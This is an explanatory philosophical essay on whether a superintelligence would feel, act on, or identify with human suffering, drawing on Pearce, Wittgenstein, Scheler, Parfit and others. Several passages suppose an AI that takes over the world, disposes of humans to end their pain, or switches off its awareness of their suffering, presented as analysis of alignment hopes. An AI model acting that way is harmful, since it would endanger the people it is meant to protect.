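# Would a Superintelligence Take Human Suffering as Its Own?

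## What the question means

Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would treat human suffering as its own. They are responding to a common worry in AI safety that an extremely capable system might not care about people and could ruin them while pursuing something else, much as humans pushed gorillas close to extinction without hating them. Many researchers try to prevent this by giving the system the right goals or by keeping control of it. These writers instead expect that a system that took human suffering as its own would protect people for roughly the same reason that anyone pulls a hand out of a fire.

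In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) argues that you cannot wantonly hurt others if you feel their pain "as your own", and he expects the most complete kind of superintelligence to feel other minds' pain this way. Davey Morse (2025), in *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, starts from self-interest instead. He assumes that a superintelligence will try to survive, and asks what it will regard as itself. If its "self" included other living things, it would fiercely protect humans as part of itself, and harming them would feel to it like self-harm.

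Pearce's statement is about what a mind feels, while Morse's is about what a mind counts as part of itself. Either could be true with the other false, though they sound similar enough that a reader could easily take one as support for the other. Telling them apart requires some terms, many of them from psychology.

### The terms

*Hyper Intelligence*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, gives a widely cited definition of superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" excludes pocket calculators and chess programs, which outperform even the best humans but only at arithmetic or chess.

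That definition doesn't mention feeling, and neither does Morse's, which describes systems ten times more powerful than humans as reasoners, managers or persuaders, and able to acquire their own resources. Pearce's "full-spectrum superintelligence" has the abilities that IQ tests measure, but also a unified conscious mind, a self and the ability to take up other beings' points of view. He expects humanity's genetically rewritten descendants to reach it, and in 2012 he thought that digital computers had no experience at all. So a machine could outdo every human at physics and diplomacy without being a full-spectrum superintelligence. The blog Qualia Computing reprinted his argument as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), and a commenter who defended it there granted that an AI without consciousness could still "take over the world".

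Suffering is an unpleasant experience that whoever has it minds and wants to stop. A toothache that keeps someone awake qualifies, but a runner's burning legs may not if she is enjoying the race. Some philosophers also require a threat to the person as a whole, meaning to what she values or who she thinks she is. A pianist with an injured hand feels the ache and also thinks she may never play again. A mind that felt her ache but didn't have that thought would have only part of her suffering.

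A self-boundary is the line an agent draws, in thought or in action, between what counts as itself and what does not. The lines drawn in thought and in action can differ slightly. A driver whose bumper is hit in a car park says "he hit me", even though he would deny that the bumper is part of him. Self-boundaries are less familiar in software, since a program has no skin and can run in many copies at once. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, claims that self-models cause behaviour and that human concepts such as self and identity need careful translation before anyone applies them to an AI.

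Psychologists have used "empathy" for many different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry cites an early definition under which glee at somebody's misfortune would count. Related words are no more settled. *A transdisciplinary framework for empathy research* uses "sympathy" for feeling with someone, whereas Malbois (2022), in *What is Sympathy?*, uses it for feeling *for* someone and keeps "empathy" for feeling with them. To avoid confusion, this report fixes the meanings of four terms.

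Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else feels, whether or not one cares. A poker player has it if he knows that his opponent is terrified of losing his rent money, even if he responds by raising the bet. It doesn't matter whether he read the man's face or heard about the rent from a friend.

Affective empathy is feeling something like what another feels because the other feels it, as when your friend is waiting for a biopsy result and your own stomach tightens. The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, adds the condition that you know the feeling came from your friend. Without that knowledge, she calls it emotional contagion, such as when panic spreads through a crowd and people don't recognize that their panic came from others. Singer also reports that cognitive and affective empathy do not correlate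 significantly across individuals, so someone who strongly shares other people's emotions is not necessarily better at working out what they think.

Concern, also called compassion or sympathy, is wanting another's good for the other's sake. In an example from Malbois, Alma's grandmother has died. A friend who is sorry because of what Alma has lost is showing concern, but one who is sorry because Alma will now miss the party is not. Concern can also differ from what the other person feels. When a friend is about to go wingsuit flying, sharing her feeling means being thrilled, while being concerned for her probably means being worried.

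Personal distress is one's own discomfort at another's suffering, and looking away can relieve it, as when a viewer changes the channel during a famine appeal. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomized trial of app-based training, links it with a wish to withdraw. Singer thinks it begins when the distinction between self and other blurs and the other's suffering becomes one's own burden. Some versions of the hope that a superintelligence would take human suffering as its own depend on a similar blurring.

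### Three readings of the hope

"It would take human suffering as its own" can mean at least three things.

On the experience reading, the superintelligence would feel human suffering. It could feel the very same pain, shared by two minds, or a second pain that resembles the first. Pearce's phrase "as your own" fits either. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see somebody hurt tend to feel pain themselves. That suggests a second pain, since a doctor could presumably numb the injured person's hand while the onlooker's hand kept hurting.

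On the motivation reading, human suffering would move the superintelligence as directly and as strongly as its own bad states do. A farmer who calls the vet because sick cows give less milk is not moved directly by the cows' suffering. Most ordinary kindness is not strong enough to qualify, because people who give to famine relief seldom give as much as they would if they were the ones starving. A system could treat a stranger's kidney stone as exactly as important as an equally serious fault in its own cooling, and work on whichever was worse, without experiencing either. The motivation reading would be true of that system, but the experience reading would be false.

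On the identity reading, the superintelligence would class humans as part of itself. A reader who commented on Morse's essay asked whether he meant "identifying" with life metaphorically or literally, and guessed that he meant only that the system would see itself as a living thing, like humans, cats and bacteria. A system could see that resemblance without regarding a cat's broken leg as its own injury. Morse's wording supports both interpretations. He says that the AI would view other striving beings as kin, which implies that they are separate from it, but he also says that harm to them would be a subtraction from the larger whole it considers "me", which is the identity reading. Even literally classing humans as part of itself might not change what the system feels or does, just as a man who counts his liver as part of himself may feel nothing from it for decades and keep drinking.

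Four cases, none of them exotic, show how far the readings can separate from one another and from concern.

| Case | Knows what the other feels? | Feels something like it? | What does it move the person to do? | Counts the other as part of the self? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A torturer who reads his victim well | Yes, in detail | No, or not enough to stop him | Adjust the torture | No |
| A bystander at an accident who feels sick and leaves | Roughly | Yes, for a moment | End her own discomfort | No |
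| A doctor who feels nothing and helps | Yes | No | Treat the patient | No |
| A person who has a diseased leg removed | There is no other; the pain is his | Yes, it is his own pain | Get rid of the leg | Yes |

A torturer has plenty of cognitive empathy, and his work depends on it. In his slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce lists torturers and interrogators among the people whom a partial and selective understanding of others makes better at their jobs. He regards such understanding as defective and holds that a complete one would bring care with it. *I understand your pain but I do not feel it*, a study of narcissism, discusses a much milder case, that of highly narcissistic people with intact cognitive empathy but lower affective empathy.

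The bystander shares something of the injured man's state, because she feels a jolt in her own shin when she sees his broken one. But then she wants her nausea to stop, and walking round the corner achieves that. If it would suit her just as well for him to go on suffering where she could neither see nor hear him, then her own discomfort moved her, and his suffering mattered only as its cause. In that case she fits the experience reading, at least briefly and in its weaker form, but not the motivation reading.

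The doctor is the opposite case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a detached recognition that someone is suffering might be enough for sympathy, even if the helper feels no matching emotion. But the doctor probably still falls short of the full motivation reading, because she goes home when her shift ends, and she wouldn't stop dealing with the kidney stone then if it were hers. Sharing more of her patients' feelings might not make her a better doctor. Empathic distress is a presumed cause of the high burnout rates among health workers, according to the trial of app-based training.

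The man with the diseased leg is in pain, and the pain moves him about as strongly as anything could. The leg is his own on any ordinary view, but he asks a surgeon to cut it off. An agent could likewise count humans as part of itself, feel their pain, badly want the pain to end, and get rid of the humans. Pearce claims only that a full-spectrum superintelligence could not hurt people *wantonly*, which does not rule this out. In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026), he calls a superintelligence devoted to abolishing suffering a potential existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

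### Caring without merging

Each of the three readings ties the superintelligence's treatment of people to how it relates to itself. It feels their pain as it feels its own, acts on their pain as it acts on its own, or counts them as part of itself. On a rival view, a mind could care about people while knowing that it is not them. For example, a mother caring for a feverish child knows that the fever is not hers, and she would be less able to help if she thought it was.

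Malbois explains such care by separating the object of an emotion, which is what it is about, from its focus, which is the person or thing for whose sake one has it. Eloise, boarding a plane, worries that it will crash. The crash would happen to her, but she worries for the sake of her children, who would lose her. Sirius worries that his ex-partner will get hurt while wingsuit flying, because he needs someone to mind the children next weekend. So someone can mind a bad thing for the sake of a person other than the one it happens to. For Malbois, concern is an emotion whose focus is another person, and one can have it without feeling that person's pain or confusing oneself with them. Max Scheler, the German philosopher whose distinctions she builds on, thought that in sympathy people neither feel the other's emotion nor take up the other's perspective.

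The rival reading can look much like the motivation reading, since a parent may well act on a child's pain as fast as on her own. The two readings differ in what the agent may decide by itself. A woman can choose to sit through an hour at the dentist for the sake of her teeth next year, but she has to ask her neighbour before putting him through the same for his. An agent that treated the neighbour's pain just as it treats its own might see no reason to ask him.

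Psychologists disagree about whether human concern works as the rival reading describes. Robert Cialdini and his collaborators proposed that when people feel strongly for someone in need, their conceptions of self and other partly merge, and this sense of oneness leads them to help. Daniel Batson, whose experiments they were reinterpreting, defended concern for the other as a motive in its own right. The rival reading describes a way of caring about people but, like the readings it competes with, does not guarantee that a superintelligence would care in that way.

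### What each kind of evidence can reach

Conceptual analysis and philosophical arguments about personal identity concern whether two minds could have one pain and whether the line between selves marks anything real. They can support or undermine the coherence of the experience and identity readings, but they can't settle what a machine would want. Theories of learning and selection concern how motives and self-models arise, so they bear on the motivation and identity readings and mostly leave feeling aside. Ethics concerns what would follow if one of the readings were true, not whether any of them is. When psychologists make people feel closer to a stranger and then count how often they help, the results bear on motivation in humans, and on identity only insofar as feeling "at one" with someone is a way of classing him as oneself. Brain imaging studies compare a person's response to her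 own pain with her response to someone else's. These studies and research on mirror-touch synaesthesia can bear on the experience reading, but only on the version with two similar pains. Researchers can also measure what a language model does and how it represents itself and others internally. These measurements bear on the motivation and identity readings but not on the experience reading, because there is no accepted test for whether a language model feels anything.

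## Whether one being can have another's pain

Nadia has a toothache, and her brother Tom winces as she bites into toast. If he tells her that he feels her pain, she will probably take it as kindness and won't ask whether they share one pain or each have their own. But the experience reading depends on the answer, because a superintelligence that felt human suffering might have the human's very pain or only a similar pain of its own.

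If two beings have the "same" pain, they could be sharing a single pain or having two pains that are alike. Power cuts can be the same in either sense. When a transformer blows and two houses go dark, a single power cut affects both. When each house blows its own fuse, there are two power cuts of the same kind, and an electrician who repairs one house does nothing for the other. Sharing a single pain sounds safer for humans, since it seems that a superintelligence could then not end its own pain without ending theirs.

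### Pain in somebody else's tooth

Ludwig Wittgenstein took up the question in the Blue Book, a set of notes he dictated to students at Cambridge in the 1930s. He thought that people who say "I can't feel his toothache" tend to confuse a claim about where pains occur with a claim about who has them. People don't normally feel pain in another person's body, but that is a fact of experience and could have been otherwise. Wittgenstein imagines feeling a pain that, with his eyes closed, he would place in his left hand. When someone asks him to touch the painful spot, he does so, looks round, and finds that he is touching his neighbour's hand. The story contains no contradiction, and Tom might likewise have an ache that he could only locate by pointing into Nadia's mouth.

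Someone who insists that Tom can't feel Nadia's pain could accept all of this. Tom would have a pain in Nadia's tooth, but it would be Tom's pain, and Nadia might feel no pain.

Wittgenstein then imagined a harder case, in which an operation connects the nerves of two people to a single hand and a wasp stings it. Both cry out, pull the same face and describe the pain in the same way. Do they have one pain or two? Wittgenstein thinks that anyone who answers "two, because mine is mine and his is his" is only announcing how he intends to use the phrase "the same pain". He could just as well announce that no two books have the same colour, because each book has its own. We can find out whether two people saw the same chair at the same time, and they can't have if one was in London and the other in Cambridge. But people have never agreed on what would settle whether two people have the same pain.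 In the later *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what the criterion of identity is supposed to be, and says that stressing a word doesn't provide one. Hauptli reproduces the remark in *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. *Are pains owner-individuated particulars?* takes it as a dismissal of the idea that a sensation essentially belongs to a single individual.

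Wittgenstein says that numbing one of two people and seeing whether the other still hurts would not show whether they share one pain or have two. Presumably his reason is that a pain with two owners could lose one and continue in the other. The one-event version is therefore less safe than it appears. A superintelligence that literally shared a man's pain might still be able to numb itself and leave him hurting.

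Wittgenstein is probably right about the shared hand, where the ordinary ways of counting pains fail. But they work well enough for mirror-touch synaesthesia, Pearce's model for how a superintelligence would feel other minds' pain. An injury starts a process in the injured person's nervous system, and the sight of it starts another in the observer's, so it would be odd to count fewer than two pains. Pearce could decide to call them one pain anyway, but Wittgenstein compares such decisions to redrawing the boundary of Devonshire, which leaves the geography unchanged.

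### Whether a pain can change owners

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that people identify particular experiences by saying whose they are. "The toothache that kept Nadia awake on Tuesday" picks out one toothache, but without the reference to Nadia, nobody could distinguish it from an exactly similar toothache in someone else's jaw. Strawson concluded that experiences get their identity from the people who have them, and that their ownership is therefore "logically non-transferable" (quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare). On this view, Nadia can't give Tom her toothache, and any toothache he starts to have is a new one.

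Strawson argued against what he called the no-ownership theory. Its defenders agreed that experiences can't pass from one owner to another and inferred that nobody owns them; an experience only depends causally on some body. Strawson replied that they couldn't state their theory without referring to owners. Not all experiences depend on body B, so the theorist has to say that all *my* experiences do. But according to the MIT notes, the theorist could say "all *these* experiences" instead, and it isn't clear why Strawson should rule that out.

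*Strawson's transcendental deduction* (1975) argues, more damagingly, that Strawson confused two sorts of necessity. Every tenant must have a landlord, because that is part of what "tenant" means, but it doesn't follow that a particular tenant could never have bought a house. Similarly, it may be necessary that every experience has an owner, but not that a particular experience has the owner it does. The paper also denies that owners are needed to tell experiences apart, holding that mental events are individuated exactly as physical events are. Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons*, likewise finds some of Strawson's main arguments dubious, though he praises the accuracy of the description Strawson gives along the way.

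If the critics are right, it is logically possible for two beings to have the same pain. But their alternative offers little support for the hope that a superintelligence would have our very pains. We usually distinguish physical events by when and where they happen and what causes them. By that standard, a pain in a data centre and a pain in a dentist's chair are two pains.

There is another reason to think that whoever feels a pain has a pain of his own. Wittgenstein noticed that "my arm is broken" can go wrong in a way that "I have a toothache" can't. After a car crash, a man might feel pain, see a broken arm beside him and take it for his when it is his neighbour's. But it would make no sense to ask whether he was sure that he was the one in pain. In 1968 Sydney Shoemaker, an American philosopher, developed this into the claim that statements like "I have a toothache" are immune to error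 through misidentification. As Lane and Liang (2011) describe his view in *Self-Consciousness and Immunity*, a person who judges "I feel pain" is aware that there is pain and, tautologically, that the pain is in himself. Tom can be wrong about what is causing his ache or which tooth it is in, but he can't feel an ache and then discover that only Nadia had it.

Lane and Liang themselves doubt this, and *Self-Identification and a Puzzle about Mental Ownership* discusses their use of empirical studies against it. The debate draws partly on somatoparaphrenia, a condition in which people with brain damage deny that one of their limbs belongs to them. If a patient feels a touch on the disowned hand and says that somebody else felt it, she seems to have misidentified who felt it. A defender of Shoemaker can reply that she still feels the touch herself, and that her mistake is in what she then says.

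Shoemaker's point is only that feeling a pain is enough to make it one's own. Even if he is right, the pain that Tom feels might also be Nadia's. A superintelligence that felt Nadia's pain would therefore need further information to know that the pain had anything to do with her. Without that information, it would be like somebody caught up in a crowd's panic, and it might start looking for faults in its own hardware.

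### Joining two brains

The American philosopher William Hirstein thinks that one person could have another's experience, and he has described the surgery this would require. In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein (2008) defends materialism, the view that conscious states are physical states, against the argument that no conscious states are physical because all conscious states are private and no physical states are. He accepts that no physical states are private but denies that all conscious states are.

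To do so he has to separate an experience from the person having it. He places conscious perceptions mainly towards the back of the cortex, in the temporal and parietal lobes. He places executive processes, which attend to those perceptions, correct them and use them to make decisions, in the prefrontal lobes. He believes that the executive processes also produce most of a person's moment-to-moment sense of being a self. Thick bundles of fibres connect the two regions. Suppose a surgeon branched the fibres coming from A's temporal lobes and connected each one to its nearest counterpart in B's prefrontal lobes. The surgeon would also add whatever other connections the brain needs for binding, the process that joins activity in different areas into one conscious state. B's executive processes would then work on A's perceptions. B might announce that he had just experienced what A sees, and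 that what A calls red is actually green.

According to Hirstein, A and B would be directly aware of the very same states, and B would not be getting a copy. But B could not have A's whole conscious state, because that includes A's executive processes, and anyone who had those too would be A. B would probably also find the experience strange and a little frightening, since A would keep altering the perceptions in ways B couldn't control. Hirstein developed the idea in a book, also called *Mindmelding* (2012). Closer to Truth's *Hirstein's Mindmelding* explains that B can say "I am experiencing your visual states" and be right about both "I" and "your", because "I" refers to B's control network and the states are A's.

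The two people therefore remain distinct. Sotala's *Book review* contrasts this with *Coalescing Minds*, an earlier paper in which he and Harri Valpola argued that joining two brains could produce a single mind. That union would be more thorough, but once it was complete, it would contain nobody else whose pain one could feel.

Levy (2014), in a review of Hirstein's *Mindmelding*, gives what is probably the best reason to doubt that B would feel what A feels. Suppose Hirstein is right that the self is the executive processes. Those processes may affect how an experience feels, both because they influence perception and because being ready to act on what one perceives has a feel of its own. If so, B changes A's experience by having it. Levy also points out that the evidence fits a rival theory at least as well, on which a brain state becomes conscious only once executive processes get access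 to it. On that theory, there would be no already conscious experience at the back of A's brain for B to share.

Pain makes Levy's objection more serious. Hirstein's examples are mostly visual, and it is fairly easy to believe that a patch of green looks much the same to whoever is attending to it. But the pianist with the injured hand has both an ache and the thought that she may never play again. Someone joined to her in Hirstein's way might feel the ache. He would not have the thought as she has it, because it depends on her plans, and planning is one of the executive processes he can't share. Two people could perhaps share one sensation as part of two quite different sufferings.

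Hirstein has probably shown that sharing a sensation isn't contradictory. When he wrote, he knew of no one who had tried the operation on humans or animals, although the Hogan twins, who are conjoined at the head, may come close to it naturally. But his case doesn't connect sharing with intelligence. B gets A's experience because a surgeon has run fibres from one brain to the other, not because B understands A very well. A superintelligence could learn everything about Nadia's toothache from scans and conversation without any such link, and it would have no prefrontal lobes for the fibres to go to. To give it our very pains, someone would have to find a way to wire it to each of us.

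### The toothache and the wince

Tom's brain is not connected to Nadia's, so if he feels anything when she is in pain, his feeling is a separate state from hers. The two states are also less alike than "I feel your pain" suggests.

Suppose Nadia has a toothache and Tom winces when he sees her face. Her toothache is about her tooth, if it is about anything, while his wince is about her. An inflamed nerve causes the toothache. The look on her face causes the wince, possibly with some help from his memory of a root canal, and he would have winced just the same if she had been acting. A dentist or an injection in her jaw can end her toothache. Tom's discomfort will end if the dentist succeeds, but it will also end if he goes into the next room, if an interesting message distracts him, or if Nadia keeps a straight face, which would do nothing for her tooth.

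Relieving Nadia's pain is therefore more likely to relieve Tom's discomfort than the reverse. If Tom helps Nadia only to stop his own discomfort, he will help only when there is no easier way to stop it, and usually there is one.

This leads to a dilemma for anyone who hopes a superintelligence would take Nadia's pain as its own. If the pain is the system's own, relieving it looks like self-interest, and the system should be satisfied with anything that stops it from hurting, including switching off the channel through which it learns about her. If the pain is hers and not the system's, the phrase "as its own" no longer explains why the system would do anything about it.

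If the system helps Nadia only to relieve its own pain, her safety depends on it never finding an easier way to do that, and a superintelligence would be good at finding one. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive therefore has reason to care about the motive, even if Nadia gets to the dentist either way and may not care much why.

Another reply is that "mine" doesn't have to mean "only mine", so perhaps one pain could belong to both Nadia and the system. Two people who own a leaking boat together each have a selfish reason to fix it. However, a joint owner can sell his share and leave his partner with the leak, and if Wittgenstein is right about the numbing test, a joint owner of a pain could give up his share too. A decent co-owner wouldn't do this because he has some regard for his partner, and he could have that regard without owning any of the boat.

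### Feeling for someone who stays someone else

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith denied that people ever have one another's feelings. He wrote that we have no immediate experience of what others feel, and that even if our brother is on the rack, we can't learn through our senses what he suffers. We have to imagine it, and the imagination can only copy the impressions of our own senses. By imagining, the onlooker gets inside the sufferer's skin, "as it were", and the two become "in some measure the same person". Smith's qualifications matter, because the onlooker's feeling is a second one, weaker than the brother's and formed from the onlooker's own sense impressions.

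Tom can form his idea of Nadia's pain from his own root canal. If Smith is right, a machine that had never hurt could learn that Nadia was in pain but could form no idea of how it felt to her. More intelligence wouldn't obviously help, since the machine would still have no pain of its own to copy.

Later in the book Smith denies that sympathy is selfish merely because it starts from imagining oneself in another's place. When he sympathizes with a man who has lost his only son, he says, he considers what he would suffer if he were that man, not what he would suffer if he had a son who died. So although Smith feels the grief himself, it is on the other man's account.

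Edith Stein, a German philosopher who wrote a book on empathy in 1917, explained more precisely how this could work by comparing empathy with memory. When Nadia remembers last year's toothache, she is remembering now, but the toothache is over. Stein called the remembering "primordial", meaning that Nadia is living through it at first hand, and the remembered toothache "non-primordial". Tom's empathy has the same structure, except that the pain it presents is Nadia's. Svenaeus (2017) summarizes empathy in Stein's sense as a feeling-based experience of another person's feeling, which develops in three steps. Roughly, Tom first sees the pain in Nadia's face. He is then drawn into it, so that he attends to the next bite much as she does. Finally, he steps back and understands the whole experience as hers. None of these steps requires her pain to pass to him.

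Stein's account avoids the dilemma because Tom has an experience of his own whose object is Nadia's pain. But this falls short of what the experience reading requires, since empathizing with a toothache might not hurt much, just as remembering one usually doesn't.

Max Scheler, writing at about the same time, also distinguished being aware of another's feeling from having it. In *The Nature of Sympathy* he argues that I can pity someone only if I am already aware of their pain, so pity can't be how I come to know of it. *I Feel You* defends his view that this awareness is a kind of feeling but not an emotion, and that one can have it without having the other person's emotion. Scheler pointed out that it doesn't require kindness either, since a cruel man must be aware of his victim's pain to enjoy it.

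Fellow-feeling, as Scheler called it, is a response to this awareness, and he thought it needs two distinct people. In his best-known example, a mother and father stand beside the body of their child. They feel one sorrow together over the child, and neither pities the other. Then a friend comes in and feels sorry *for* them. The friend's feeling is about their grief. If he came to feel the loss as his own, he would be a third mourner, and nobody would be there to comfort them. Scheler was partly answering Schopenhauer, who had explained compassion by saying that all beings are fundamentally one. Scheler thought that if this were so, there would strictly be no other person to feel compassion for.

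Scheler distinguished fellow-feeling from emotional contagion and from emotional identification, in which people lose themselves in one another. *Max Scheler and Adam Smith on Sympathy* links both contagion and identification to the mass movements he saw growing in Germany. Unity can be dangerous, as in a lynch mob, but Scheler didn't oppose every kind. *The ‘Einsfühlung’ in Max Scheler and the possibility of a dialogue* emphasizes the importance he gave to identification, through which living things can recognize themselves in a single stream of life, as long as this doesn't erase their separate bodies.

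Scheler's argument is only about what counts as fellow-feeling. An agent that could no longer distinguish itself from Nadia would not be compassionate in his sense, but it might still get her tooth fixed, and she might not care whether it counted as compassionate.

Smith, Stein and Scheler all describe people who feel something, but the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asked whether a helper has to feel anything. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he distinguished commitment from sympathy, which he defined more narrowly than Malbois does, as concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. It is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen regarded action based on sympathy as in an important sense egoistic, because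 the person who acts is pained by the other's pain and gains from its relief. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, warns that other writers have oversimplified Sen's view, and argues that altruism can go with either sympathy or commitment.

"Egoistic" does seem too harsh for some cases. Tom's discomfort may be a sign that he cares about Nadia, rather than the thing he is trying to cure. If he would refuse a pill that made him forget about her tooth, and would ring the dentist instead, he wants more than an end to his own discomfort, unlike the bystander at the accident.

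Someone acting from commitment may have no discomfort to treat. Tom might feel cheerful and still drive Nadia to an emergency dentist at two in the morning, knowing that he will be tired and miserable at work the next day. He might do it for Nadia's sake or to keep a promise to their mother, so commitment isn't quite the same as concern. In either case, her pain doesn't have to become his before it gives him a reason to drive her. A machine that felt nothing could in principle act on the same reason, and it would have no discomfort of its own to escape by leaving her at home.

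## Whether the boundary between selves is real

Every account so far assumes that Tom and Nadia are two people. Some philosophers deny this. Others accept it but think the difference between Tom and Nadia is less deep than it seems, perhaps not deep enough to justify Tom in minding his own toothache more than his sister's. If either group is right, people who favour their own pain are making a mistake, and a superintelligence should be better than people at noticing mistakes. This is the metaphysical case for the identity reading. It is attractive because a superintelligence would then become kind by thinking clearly, without anyone having to build kindness in.

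### Suffering without an owner

The most discussed early version is in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a long Sanskrit poem about how to live as a bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Tradition attributes it to Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist monk who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably lived sometime between the late seventh and the mid-eighth century. The argument is in verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter, on meditation.

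Śāntideva points out that people already guard against pains they don't feel. A hand protects a foot, though the foot's pain isn't the hand's. A young man saves for his old age, though the old man's hardships don't hurt him now. Someone who says "but that will be me" is, in Śāntideva's view, imagining things. The poem then denies that suffering belongs to anybody. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, translate the verses and compare several ways of reading them. The reading closest to an early Indian commentary by Prajñākaramati gives an argument of roughly this form:

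1. A whole that consists of parts is not ultimately real. "Army" is a convenient name for elephants, horses and foot soldiers, and "queue" for one ant after another.
2. A person is such a whole. At any one time he is a collection of bodily and mental events, like the army, and over time he is a series of them, like the queue.
3. So persons are not ultimately real, and no suffering ultimately has an owner.
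4. Moments of suffering are ultimately real, and they are bad by their nature.
5. If suffering has no owner, then nobody can cite its owner as a reason to prevent one case of it and ignore another.
6. So there is reason to prevent all suffering or none.
7. Everyone agrees that there is reason to prevent some suffering, at least their own.
8. So there is reason to prevent all suffering, wherever it occurs.

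Premise 2 is less strange than it sounds. A list of what makes up Tom would include his body, memories, moods and plans, and it is hard to say what else belongs on it.

The earlier comparisons are weaker than this argument. As Priest and colleagues object, a hand and a foot belong to one working body, and a crowd of people doesn't obviously form one. The comparison with old age has a similar problem. If Tom drinks too much tonight, he, not Nadia, will have the hangover tomorrow. That causal link gives him a reason to be prudent even if tomorrow's Tom isn't strictly identical to tonight's.

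Most of the verses about ownerless suffering are probably late additions. In an older and shorter version of the poem, the lines about the hand and the foot lead to the idea that all beings are parts of one world, and the reader is meant to identify with other people's bodies, which is close to the identity reading. A later reviser added the claim that there is no self to identify with anything. Priest and colleagues doubt that the two ideas fit together, and the ideas would probably affect a superintelligence differently. A superintelligence that drew its self-boundary around humanity would have a very large self to defend, while one that stopped drawing a boundary would have none and might not care whether it survived.

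Premise 4 is awkward for Śāntideva because he belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing, including suffering, is ultimately real. Persons and pains both exist only "conventionally", as armies do. If Tom may disregard the difference between himself and Nadia because it is merely conventional, he may disregard her toothache for the same reason. *The Reality of Altruism* (Siderits, 2000) suggests that Śāntideva was teaching in stages, first borrowing a simpler Buddhist theory on which pains are ultimately real, then correcting it in the ninth chapter.

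### Schopenhauer on compassion

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who admired Indian thought, drew a metaphysical conclusion from compassion. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) he says that people act from egoism, malice or compassion, and that only compassion gives an action moral worth. He found compassion mysterious because normally only what is good or bad for me moves me directly, yet when I feel compassion, another person's suffering does too. He thought this could happen only if I identified with the other person to some extent, so that the difference between us was no longer absolute.

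Schopenhauer rejected an earlier theory that compassion comes from a brief illusion of being the sufferer. In his view, Tom knows the whole time that Nadia is the one in pain, and he feels the pain as hers, in her person.

To explain how this is possible, Schopenhauer used Immanuel Kant's doctrine that space and time belong to how things appear to us, not to things as they are in themselves. He argued that we can count two people only because they occupy different places or times, so without space and time nothing would make them two. On this view, Tom and Nadia are two appearances of a single underlying reality, which Schopenhauer called the will, and a compassionate person acts on this truth even without having read any philosophy.

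The step from "not many" to "one" is doubtful. If counting applies only to appearances, then the underlying reality isn't one in the ordinary sense either. Schopenhauer accepted this and said he meant "one" in a sense that has nothing to do with number. But then it's unclear why this unity should make Nadia's pain Tom's concern, any more than it makes trivial facts about her his concern.

Even if all beings are one, as Schopenhauer believed, they can still hurt each other. When a wolf eats a sheep, he sees a single will feeding on itself. In *The World as Will and Representation*, he writes that a person who sees completely through the illusion of separateness regards all the world's suffering as his own and tends to stop wanting life at all. He had ascetics and saints in mind, and he admired them. A superintelligence that followed their example completely might do no harm, but it might also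 do very little to help.

### Parfit and the divided brain

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that persons are less separate than they think, without appealing to a hidden reality behind appearances. He defended reductionism, which Harris (2011) also discusses in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* On this view, being the same person from one year to the next consists only in more particular facts, such as the survival of the brain and the links between earlier and later memories, intentions and character traits. Once we know all of those, there is no further fact about whether it is still the same person.

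His best-known argument is about a person who divides. Suppose Nadia is one of identical triplets. Her body is failing, and an accident has destroyed her sisters' brains but left their bodies healthy. Surgeons put the left half of Nadia's brain into one sister's body and the right half into the other's. Assume that either half could preserve her memories and character. Two women, Ann and Beth, wake up. Each seems to remember biting into the toast and is sure that she is Nadia.

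If the surgeons had transplanted only the left half of Nadia's brain and thrown the right half away, most people would say that she had survived as Ann. Some people have lived on after losing much of one hemisphere, so half a brain seems to be enough. By the same reasoning, if only the right half had survived, she would have survived as Beth. But both halves survived. Nadia can't be only one of them, because Ann and Beth have equally good claims. She can't be both if Ann and Beth are two people, and they certainly look like two, since they can live in different cities and play tennis against each other. The remaining answer is that Nadia is neither, so she no longer exists.

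Yet it would be odd for Nadia to dread the operation as she would dread dying. Her relation to Ann contains everything it would have contained if Beth had never woken up, and in that case Nadia would have survived. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. He concludes that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories and character, not identity, and Nadia's memories and character continue in both Ann and Beth. If Nadia learns beforehand that Ann will wake up with a toothache, she has as much reason to dread it as she would a toothache of her own, even though Ann isn't strictly her.

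Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism, treats the possibility of one person dividing into two as a sign that reductionism must be wrong. Siderits replies that this claim needs an argument, which Williams hasn't given. People may find division inconceivable only because nobody can yet transplant half a brain, and Tibetan Buddhists reportedly allow that one person can be reborn as two. A program that runs in several copies might find Parfit's conclusion less surprising than we do.

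Parfit found his conclusion consoling. He wrote that the difference between his life and other lives now seemed smaller, and that "other people are closer". But the divided brain shows only that Nadia can reasonably care about someone who isn't her if that person has her memories and character. Tom has neither, so if those links are what matter, Nadia still has far more reason to dread Ann's toothache than Tom's.

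To get from there to impartial concern, one needs something like a question that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick put to egoists. If a self is only a series of feelings, why should one part of the series care more about another part than about a different series? According to Vaccha, a website that reproduces the passage, Parfit quotes it and develops an argument it inspired. An egoist can answer that the parts of one series are more closely connected. Parfit thought it defensible either to say that these connections still justify special concern for one's own future or to deny it, and Harris notes that he stayed agnostic. So a reader can accept all of Parfit's metaphysics and still favour himself.

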